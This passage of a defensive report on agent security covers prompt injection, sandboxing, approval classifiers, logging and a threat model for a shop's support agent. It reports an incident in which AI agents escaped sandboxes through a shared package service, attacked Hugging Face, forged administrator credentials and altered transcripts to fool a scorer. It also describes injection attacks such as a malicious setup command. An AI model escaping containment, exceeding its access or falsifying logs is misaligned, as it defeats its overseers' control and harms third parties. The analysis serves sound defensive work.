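Without the checks, attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, whose planner sometimes opened a variable containing an injection. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. Averaged over the four groups, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES with the checks did better, at 50%, but still completed about two fifths fewer tasks than the ordinary agent without them.

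Part of the loss came from the model. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on those tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures occurred because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and the monitor cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

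The zero also depends on good labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack tested. An operator has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from. If the shop trusted everything in its own database, it would also trust the delivery notes that customers type at checkout.

Even with perfect labels, FIDES tracks only what data contains, so an observer can still learn something from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the agent books a clinic appointment only when a test result is positive, the booking reveals the result even though no secret value reaches the clinic. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every publicly visible call once the agent has read anything secret.

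### From fixed workflow to free agent

CaMeL is one of several ways to give a model limited freedom. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. Its premise is that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Five of them fit roughly on a scale between the shop's original workflow and its agent.

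| Design | What the model decides | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Nothing | Requests that the author didn't foresee |
| Action selector | Which predefined action to run | Any response to the result, which the model never sees |
| Plan-then-execute | The list of calls, before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan after finding something unexpected |
| Map-reduce | A narrow answer about each document, given separately | Details that don't fit the answer, and comparisons between documents |
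| Dual LLM | The next step, using names that stand for untrusted text | Choosing a step by reading the text itself |
| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | A whole program, written in advance | Steps that the program doesn't provide for |
| Free agent | Every step, after reading everything | A guarantee against injection |

Some rows offer narrower protection than the word "guarantee" suggests. In plan-then-execute, suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or make the assistant send another email, but it can rewrite the message to the boss. In map-reduce, suppose a separate model checks whether each file is an invoice. An injection in a file can cause the model to classify it as an invoice, but the file's author could have achieved the same result by writing a fake invoice.

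The sixth pattern, context minimization, removes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness deletes the customer's message before the model receives the prices and writes its reply. This removes the instruction along with everything else the customer wrote, which makes it harder to answer a complaint considerately. The query also needs limits, because the model wrote it while the injection was still in the prompt.

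For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimization. The shop could handle most of its tickets that way, since many customers only want to know where their parcel is. The ticket about the cracked mug doesn't fit a list of predefined answers, so it could go to staff, or to a quarantined model that suggests a refund for ordinary code to approve within a limit. A shop can use different patterns for different tickets, and the least restrictive pattern that any ticket needs is a poor choice for the rest.

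### Recovering some of the lost usefulness

Several systems from 2026 try to keep the protection while blocking less. In ELBA, subordinate agents may call tools after reading untrusted data if the labels allow it, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model may not call any. ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced and about 15% more without them. The comparison comes from the paper that introduces ELBA and covers only one of AgentDojo's four task groups.

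Other systems try to identify which parts of the prompt influenced an output, so that the harness can drop the labels from the other parts. *Sightline* (2026) does this for each tool call. In a test on AgentDojo with Qwen3-8B, a small model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the injected text, and an integrity policy that used Sightline's labels let none of them through.

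NeuroTaint, the tracker from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), does especially well when untrusted data is in the prompt but doesn't affect the result. It raised one false alarm in 140 such cases, compared with 94 for FIDES. It also detected 37 of 40 flows in which data influenced the agent's choice of steps without appearing in the output, while FIDES detected 17. It did badly when several sources covered the same subject, wrongly flagging all 14 harmless cases of that kind, while FIDES flagged nine. That weakness would matter to the shop, where 20 tickets in one morning may all concern late parcels.

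These trackers make security depend on an estimate that can be wrong, which labels were supposed to prevent. Under the cautious rule, the harness may block too much, but it never loses a label. A tracker that estimates influence will sometimes be wrong, and when it drops a label that should have stayed, the monitor approves the call based on incorrect labels. The tracker is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and its measured miss rate covers only the attacks in the test.

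Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that relies less on the estimate. It identifies the messages that seem to have influenced the model's response, discards the response, and has the model write a new one from those messages alone. The new response can't contain anything from the messages left out, so it needs only the labels of those that remain. If the selection omits something important, the result is usually a worse answer rather than a leak. The method requires at least one more call to the model, and the discarded messages can still affect which ones it keeps. In the shop's trace, it would keep the request to tell the courier about nine o'clock and drop both customers' data, so the email could go out.

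## Isolation, human approval and monitoring

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. When an agent has a shell, one permitted call can start a program that opens files and network connections without going through the gateway. Operators therefore run such programs inside a sandbox. They may also ask a person to approve risky actions, and they keep logs to find and stop whatever gets past the other controls.

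### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is a set of limits that an operating system or virtual machine enforces on a running program. It can restrict which folders the program reads or changes, which other processes it starts or interferes with, and which network addresses it contacts. The operator also chooses which credentials to put in the sandbox, and the program can't steal the ones left out.

These limits apply whatever text the model has read, but they are only as strong as the software that enforces them. Programs in a container, a common kind of sandbox, share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that compromises it must still break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

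A sandbox cannot distinguish a permitted action that somebody wanted from one that nobody wanted. Even if the shop's agent can connect only to the database, the payment service and the mail server, a dishonest refund uses the same permitted connection as an honest one. Similarly, a sandbox that lets a coding agent edit a project would have allowed the five-minute delay that NVIDIA's test library made Codex add. Catching either the refund or the delay requires a rule about the task itself.

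Sandboxes are also a lot of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. For example, developers usually want a coding agent to install software packages, so somebody has to give the sandbox access to a package server.

### A fresh machine with shared services

GitHub's hosted runners isolate ordinary automation jobs by giving each one a new virtual machine, which GitHub discards afterwards. A malicious build script can steal the secrets available to its own job, but anything it plants on the machine disappears before the next job starts.

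A long-lived agent loses this protection if it keeps memory between tasks. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a harness design, lists the danger that memory from one task will expose sensitive information in a later one. An injection can also persist in memory, as one did in ChatGPT's. The shop's agent is closest to a build runner if it starts every ticket with an empty prompt and no notes. If the shop lets it keep notes on regular customers, one customer's text may influence how it treats another.

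Data can also pass between disposable machines through a service they share. OpenAI gave each agent in its research environment a separate container, but many agents used the same credential for one copy of Artifactory, a program that stores and supplies software packages. OpenAI hosted it so that agents could install packages without contacting the internet directly. On May 12, 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The notes outlasted the containers and became a message board.

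The agents did not have to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because the shared credential already let them write to the service. A scan for known vulnerabilities would therefore have missed the channel.

Build runners have the same problem if they share a writable cache, because a fresh machine can load tampered software from it. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted program image in Artifactory's cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that another run had used it.

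### The Hugging Face incident

The message board became part of the most serious known failure of isolation for AI agents. That July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

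By July 8, agents had used Artifactory to reach the public internet, which their sandboxes were supposed to prevent. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left exposed online and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. They did all this, and also downloaded four private code repositories, without direction from an outside attacker.

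OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them properly. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

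*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the failure using three older principles. One of them, complete mediation, failed because Artifactory gave the agents a way around the network limits. OpenAI's report has good evidence for this. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked it, but it then got out through Artifactory.

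Information also flowed between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, because all of them could write to the same service. Finally, the agents had more privilege than they needed to fetch packages, since their access to Artifactory let them make arbitrary internet requests. A read-only service offering a fixed set of packages, with no way for agents to choose an outside address, would have left much less to exploit.

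### Whether any containment can hold

The incident also supports a more pessimistic view, that a sufficiently capable model will find a way out of any system meant to confine it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox before the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get past it. OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory on July 5. It took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable routes, but the agents had internet access and a message board again by July 8.

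On July 19, agents went further, using a recently published kernel flaw to break out of one of Artifactory's containers and eventually gaining administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A defender has to close every route because thousands of agents can search for an open one and share what they find.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that these failures show incomplete implementation and don't establish that containment is inherently ineffective. This is convincing for the message board and the route to the internet, since OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated runs to a large, general-purpose program with internet access. It is less convincing for the kernel flaw, because every sandbox has to trust some complicated software. Narrow permissions did work in some cases. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine, but the system refused its attempts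 to read the cluster's stored secrets. Other agents got much further with other credentials.

The reply is also hard to disprove, because after any breach somebody can identify a missing check and call the implementation incomplete. To test the claim, designers would have to commit beforehand to a full list of the connections, credentials, shared services and trusted programs in the sandbox. Testers could then give highly capable agents a fixed amount of time and computing power to escape.

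If the agents escaped through a connection the designers had overlooked, the result would support the reply. If they kept breaking the trusted programs themselves, even after designers had made those programs small and reviewed them carefully, the pessimists would have the better case. The effort each escape took would also matter. A test with no escapes would settle the question only for the models and budget tested.

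OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code, and added a second, independent layer of network controls that code inside the environment should not be able to change. These changes follow from the reply, but OpenAI's reports do not include a test that would show whether they are enough.

As long as enforcement works and stays the same, removing a permission can't reopen anything that the old rules blocked, whereas retraining a model may make it resist one attack better and another worse. Many agents also need far less access than OpenAI's did. The shop's agent has four tools and doesn't need a shell or a package installer, so the shop can leave both out.

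### Human approval has an error rate

A person can sometimes catch problems that a sandbox cannot detect, such as a refund that makes no sense, but only if they read the approval request.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic measured mistaken approvals more directly in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

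Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, an approval step would let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with real data. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts. But real users seem to tire of the prompts too. In Anthropic's usage data, about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

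Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests.

The shop could apply this by asking staff to approve a few large or unusual refunds and letting code handle the rest. The approval screen should show the order, price and delivery date directly from the database. If it shows only the agent's summary, an attacker who has manipulated the agent can also influence what the approver reads.

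### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar mode called auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions.

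Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the mistakes had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to spot.

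These commands were not designed to fool the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to find its weaknesses, and it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%.

Auto mode also did better in real sessions, though the evidence is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. People also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

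The commissioned test in which none of 720 injections succeeded is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because Anthropic's latest models failed only 0.09% of the time in the same test with no permission checks. That left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

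A classifier is a model, so an attacker can search for calls that it wrongly allows, as Rehberger did in his targeted attack on auto mode. Classifiers suit routine work, where the realistic alternative is a tired person clicking "approve". For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves. Users are more likely to review carefully if such requests are rare.

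### Approving a command without knowing its effect

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a command whose text doesn't reveal what it will do. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, their work at 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding flaws in AI systems. They prepared a repository with ordinary setup instructions and a package that would not run until it was initialized. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project working, it installed the project's dependencies, encountered the package's error message and ran the setup command that the message recommended.

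That command started a script, which fetched a payload from a source the attacker controlled and ran it. The attacker gained the developer's access to the machine, including any keys in the developer's environment. The repository contained no malicious code for a scanner or reviewer to find, and the attacker could change the payload at any time without touching the repository.

Installing a project's dependencies has long run more code than developers expect, but an agent makes this riskier because it follows error messages as if they were advice. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. For this to work, the harness would have to fetch the content once and run the exact copy the user saw, since the source could change after the check. The fetched code might also fetch more code.

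A sandbox can limit the damage without predicting what the command will do. If the setup runs with no keys and can reach only approved package servers, the script either fails to get its content or has little to steal. The network limits must cover domain name lookups as well as ordinary connections, because lookups can deliver instructions and, as the `ping` flaw in Claude Code showed, leak data.

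### What to record

Logs often reveal an intruder with a stolen password because the login comes from an unfamiliar place or unfamiliar software. But a manipulated agent calls approved tools from the usual server with the shop's own credentials, so the log entry for a 49-euro refund looks the same whether the customer told the truth or planted a prompt injection.

What differs is the text that led to the call, so a useful log has to include it. Without such a record, Jin and colleagues warn, the operator may be unable to determine which tool call or decision caused a failure. They propose structured records that an investigator can replay. Simply running the agent again is a poor substitute, because the model may choose differently the second time. For each tool call, the shop should record:

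- the exact arguments, the result and the credential used;
- the text in the prompt at that moment, and where each part came from;
- the model's version, its settings and the shop's instructions;
- the rule or person that allowed or refused the call, and what that person saw.

These records contain customers' private messages, so the shop must restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

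The agent must not be able to edit its own log. OpenAI's agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while another ran. METR found alterations, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool the evaluation's automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people. But OpenAI's technical report states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may refer to different records. Either way, the safest place to record a call is outside the agent's machine, at the gateway or the service that receives it. The shop can also compare its log with the payment service's own list of refunds.

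### Failed calls and missed warnings

Failed tool calls are a useful early signal because an attacker often has to experiment. JAW, for example, needed more than two attempts on average to complete an attack. In the shop, warning signs would include requests for another customer's order, repeated attempts at refunds just above the limit, and calls to tools that don't exist. Agents also make failed calls in normal use, so the shop needs to know its usual failure rate before it can recognize an unusual one. An attacker who has practised on a private copy may succeed on the first try and leave no failed calls.

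The OpenAI incident included several such signals. On May 8 an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service returned errors. About 35 hours later, an agent got through.

OpenAI also received plainer warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

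OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations, which was part of the problem. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence about how they would handle a different kind of attack. OpenAI also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

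### Limiting the damage

The harm an attacker can do depends partly on how long it takes someone to respond. If the shop caps each refund at 50 euros and allows ten an hour, the most it can lose is:

50 euros × 10 refunds an hour × hours until someone stops the agent

An eight-hour overnight attack could therefore cost the shop 4,000 euros. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came 11 days after agents regained internet access. With a delay that long, the shop could lose 132,000 euros. A daily limit of 500 euros would reduce the loss to about 5,500 euros, but it would send some honest customers to staff on busy days.

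Reversible actions give the operator more time to intervene. The shop could hold refunds until the end of the day, so that staff can cancel suspicious ones before any money moves. The agent could mark an order as closed instead of deleting it. Emails can't be recalled, so the shop has more reason to check them before they are sent. The shop also needs a switch in the gateway that turns off refunds immediately but leaves order lookups working, because staff will hesitate to use a switch that shuts down the whole support desk.

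Revoking a credential stops its further use, but it doesn't recover stolen data or cancel access the attacker already created. OpenAI revoked the agents' Artifactory credentials on July 5. On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials, which let them make new ones with administrator rights. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts created by agents and begin rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

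An agent with memory needs the same treatment. If a malicious ticket has altered the notes the shop's agent keeps, the agent will still read them after the shop replaces its payment key. The shop can undo the change if it keeps dated copies of the notes and a record of which ticket prompted each entry. Otherwise it may have to delete all the notes.

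## A complete threat model for one agent

A threat model sets out what a system has to protect, who could harm it and by what route, which controls apply, and what risk remains. Suppose the shop has rebuilt its support agent and wants a threat model before putting it to work. The new version works like this:

- Customers log in to write a ticket. Each ticket starts with an empty prompt, and the agent keeps no notes.
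- The agent has the same four tools as before, and no shell or web browser.
- Every tool call passes through a gateway, a small program that the shop wrote. The gateway looks up only the logged-in customer's orders and emails only the address on the order.
- The gateway refunds each order at most once, for up to 50 euros and never more than the customer paid. It allows 20 refunds in any 24 hours, and the money can only go back to the card that paid. Staff handle everything else.
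- For a late parcel, the gateway checks the delivery date in the database. For a damaged item, it relies on the agent's judgement.

### Assets, writers and credentials

The shop has to protect its money, customers' personal data, credentials and ability to answer customers. It also needs customers to trust email from its address, and it needs logs that show what happened. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add "agency control", which means keeping the model within its user's intent, its tools' privileges and the organization's policy. The shop therefore also has to protect its authority to grant refunds, which an attacker can misuse without stealing anything.

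Customers can write text the agent reads, in tickets and in the notes they type at checkout. A stranger can also open an account and write a ticket. The courier supplies delivery dates, staff write the instructions, and the publishers of the platform's connectors control the code that returns results. The model's developer writes nothing in the prompt but determines how the model responds to it.

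A published list of attackers is a useful check on such an inventory. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response to the US government from the AI agent company Perplexity, lists content providers, component providers, network attackers, insiders, and people with access to users' devices. The shop might have missed network attackers. The platform starts the agent when it receives a message at a web address called a webhook, and somebody who finds that address could send a forged ticket without logging in. The shop might also have missed malware on the computer of an employee who approves large refunds.

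The agent version has four credentials, one more than the workflow, because the harness needs a key to pay for the model. Each can be narrow:

- **Database:** it can read orders but change nothing.
- **Payment:** only the gateway holds this key.
- **Mail:** it can send messages but not read the shop's inbox, which an ordinary mail password would also open.
- **Model:** it has a monthly spending cap.

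The agent also sends customers' messages and order details to the model's developer with every ticket, unless the shop runs the model itself. The workflow never did this. This disclosure happens without any attack, and the shop has to decide whether its contract with the developer makes it acceptable.

### Possible effects, from worst to mildest

1. Somebody steals a credential. The payment key is the worst to lose, because its holder can refund any order without going through the gateway. The shop can replace a key but can't undo what the thief did with it.
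2. The wrong person receives customer data. The shop can't get it back.
3. The agent sends a false or malicious email in the shop's name. The shop can send a correction, but some customers may already have acted on the message.
4. The shop pays an undeserved refund. Staff can cancel it if the gateway holds refunds until the end of the day, but may not recover the money afterwards.
5. The agent turns down an honest claim. Staff can reverse this if the customer complains, and some customers won't.
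6. The agent stops answering or runs up a large model bill. The first ends when the shop restores service, and the spending cap limits the second.

The ranking would be different for another business. A medical supply shop, for example, might put the disclosure of one customer's orders above the loss of the payment key.

### Every path from a writer to an effect

| Writer | Channel | Effect | Control in the fixed-workflow version | Control in the agent version |
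|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a new account | Ticket | Another customer's data, or a refund | The reply goes to the address on the order | The account has no orders, so the gateway refuses every lookup and refund |
| A dishonest customer | Ticket | Refund for an undamaged item | Staff handle damage claims | The agent's judgement, then the refund limits |
| A customer at checkout | Poisoned order note | The agent treats a false approval as genuine | No step interprets the note | The gateway leaves notes out of lookup results; refund limits |
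| Someone who finds the webhook | Forged ticket | The agent acts on a request the customer never made | The platform checks the ticket system's signature; money returns to the real customer | The same |
| The courier | Wrong delivery date | Refund for a parcel that arrived on time | None | The refund limits |
| A connector's publisher, or whoever compromises it | Malicious update | Stolen credentials or false order data | Staff approve each new version, but the connector holds the payment key | Staff approve each new version, and the payment key is in the gateway |
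| Someone who exploits a flaw in the platform | The platform's server | Theft of every credential stored there | Fast updates | Fast updates; the gateway runs on another machine |
| No attacker | An honest but unclear ticket | Mistaken refund or refusal | The same rule for every order; staff decide the rest | Refund limits; staff check a sample |
| The model's developer | Model update | More mistakes, or weaker resistance to injection | There is no model | Fixed model version; new tests before any change; the same limits |
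| Staff, or malware on their computers | Instructions, limits and approvals | Rules that are too loose, or a bad large refund | A second person approves changes | The same |
| Anyone | A flood of tickets | A long queue and a large model bill | Limit on form submissions | Ticket limit per account; spending cap |

The stranger's ticket is one of the weaker attack paths, even if its text completely controls the model, because the gateway takes the customer's identity from the login. A dishonest customer can do more, because they have an order and can lie about its condition. Injected instructions add little to that lie, since the gateway would pay the same refund either way.

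A poisoned order note works best on an agent that treats the shop's database as trustworthy. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a training workshop, uses the example of an agent that approves a 50,000-dollar invoice because its description claims that the chief financial officer had already approved it. In the shop, a customer's note can reach only that customer's own tickets, so poisoning it gives the customer little that writing the ticket doesn't. This would change if staff asked the agent to summarize a day's orders, because one note could then influence the agent's report on all of them. The drawback of leaving the notes out is that the agent can't see that a customer asked the courier to leave a parcel with a neighbour.

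The compromised connector is more dangerous in the fixed workflow than in the agent version, but only because the shop moved the payment key when it rebuilt the system. The shop should give the workflow the same gateway. Even with the gateway, a malicious mail connector could send anything from the shop's address. Approving each update reduces that risk only if someone examines the new version.

### The most the shop can lose through refunds

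The gateway's two limits give a simple bound:

50 euros × 20 refunds = 1,000 euros in any 24 hours

This calculation doesn't depend on the injection rate. Even if an attacker completely controlled the model on every ticket, the shop would lose at most 1,000 euros a day through the agent's refunds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for security properties like this one, enforced outside the model.

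The model's robustness still affects how much of the 1,000 euros the shop should expect to lose. If attackers send *n* tickets a day and each has a probability *p* of producing a refund, then

expected daily loss ≤ the smaller of 50*np* and 1,000 euros

With 1,000 such tickets, the bound reaches 1,000 euros at a success rate of 2% and stays there up to 100%. Unlike the formula for repeated attempts, this one doesn't assume that attempts are independent, because the expected number of successes is *np* whether or not they are.

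The bound depends on details of the gateway that a developer could easily get wrong:

- **Simultaneous requests.** If two refund requests arrive together and both find a count of 19, both might go through. The gateway has to reserve a place in the count before it sends any money.
- **Unclear results.** When the connection to the payment service fails, the refund may or may not have happened. It must keep its place in the count until the shop finds out.
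- **The edge of the day.** A count that resets at midnight would allow 40 refunds, worth 2,000 euros, within a few minutes. The gateway therefore counts back over the previous 24 hours.
- **Other routes.** The bound fails if a copy of the payment key remains on the platform, or if the agent can change the limits.

The shop also has to choose the limits. Legitimate refunds count towards the 20, so an attacker could use up the limit and leave honest customers waiting for staff. The one-refund-per-order rule makes this harder, because the attacker needs up to 20 paid orders. The total loss still depends on how many days an attack lasts, so reaching the limit should alert a person as well as stop further refunds.

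### Losses outside the bound

Disclosure of customer data is the biggest omission. If the shop had kept the refund limits but let the agent look up any order, an agent handling 300 tickets a day with ten lookups each could have exposed up to 3,000 orders a day without issuing a refund. A cap of 100 lookups a day would still allow 100 irreversible disclosures. The gateway avoids this by restricting lookups to the customer's own orders, but someone who steals a customer's password could still read that customer's orders through the agent.

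Emails have no comparable limit either. The gateway controls who receives a message, but it can't check whether the content is true. The agent might promise a customer a 500-euro refund that it can't issue, and the shop would then have to honour the promise or explain the mistake. Templates for the common cases leave fewer emails for the model to write.

A filter for injections could send suspicious tickets to staff, but Li and colleagues warn about the number of false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of every 10,000 tickets contain an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tickets. Staff would receive nine attacks and about 100 false alarms, so roughly 92% of the flagged tickets would be harmless. The shop might accept this, since reading 109 tickets isn't much work, but automatically rejecting them all would be a bad idea.

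Losses from ordinary mistakes fall within the bound but may never come near it. If the agent accepts ten damage claims a day and one is undeserved, at an average of 30 euros, the shop loses nearly 11,000 euros a year with no attacker involved and without reaching the daily limit. Staff can find these mistakes by checking a random sample of accepted claims. If one in ten is wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one, although the reviewer still has to recognize it. Li and colleagues also point out that a system recovering from a failure may repeat an action. Here, the rule of one refund per order prevents a repeated refund.

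### Changes that require a new review

The shop has seven kinds of writer (strangers, customers, network attackers, the courier, connector publishers, the model's developer and staff) and six kinds of effect, which makes 42 possible pairs. A new tool that adds one effect creates seven more pairs to examine, and a new kind of writer creates six. The shop should therefore decide what to review according to what has changed:

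- **A new source of text.** If the agent starts reading the courier's tracking pages, the shop must trace everyone who can write on those pages to every effect. A general web browser would add far more writers and also a way to send data out.
- **A new tool or a wider permission.** Every existing writer might be able to reach the new effect.
- **Memory.** Notes would connect tickets that are now separate.
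- **A change to the gateway or its limits.** The shop has to recalculate the bound and test that the gateway enforces it.
- **A new model, setting or set of instructions.** No new path appears, but the probability of failure may change on every path that runs through the model. The shop should rerun its tests on its own tickets before switching.
- **An update to a connector or the platform.** Somebody should check whether it asks for new permissions or contacts new addresses.

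*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) calls outdated threat models "the real enemy". Leath and Huang's open-source tool, TITO, scans each proposed code change, reports only the threats that the change adds, and can block the change if a threat is serious enough. This works well for new tools and connectors, which normally appear in the code. But the scan can't detect changes made outside the code, such as an unannounced model update or a manager raising a limit on a settings page. To catch those, the shop has to rely on its log of model versions and settings.

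### What four published frameworks would find

Security teams usually start a threat model from an existing framework. STRIDE, an older framework from Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat to consider at each boundary between components: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open security community, published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Its ten risks run from ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, to ASI10, Rogue Agents (Giskard, 2025). *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes MITRE ATLAS as a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model to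 the wider ecosystem of agents, and identifies threats that cross them.

The next table applies each framework to five of the shop's paths. The entries are judgements based on the frameworks' categories, and an experienced analyst might find more with any of the frameworks.

| Path | STRIDE | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's ticket | Elevation of privilege | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt injection | A chain from the model to the tools |
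| Poisoned order note | Tampering | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | Prompt injection | The data layer, then the same chain |
| Compromised connector | Tampering, information disclosure | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain compromise | The agent framework or ecosystem layer |
| Mistaken refund, no attacker | No clear category | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Outside its scope | Only if the analyst considers errors |
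| Ordinary model update | No clear category | No clear category | Outside its scope | The model layer, if the analyst considers changes |

The OWASP list fits the shop best. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI02 as covering misuse caused by ambiguous prompts and excessive privilege as well as poisoned input, so it includes honest mistakes. Under ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, the shop would also consider whether a misleading summary from the agent could fool the employee approving a large refund. STRIDE is better for ordinary threats such as the forged webhook message, and its repudiation category also covers a customer who receives a refund and later denies requesting it. ATLAS is more useful to a team planning test attacks than to one deciding on a refund limit.

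Leath and Huang argue that MAESTRO finds dangers that STRIDE misses, because STRIDE examines components one at a time. TITO scanned an agent with tools including a shell, file access and a database, and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The valuable finding was that a user's message reached the model, the model's output reached the tools unchecked, and saved conversations could carry an injection into later tasks. A careful analyst could find this chain with STRIDE by treating the model as a component that its input can control, but MAESTRO makes analysts more likely to look for it.

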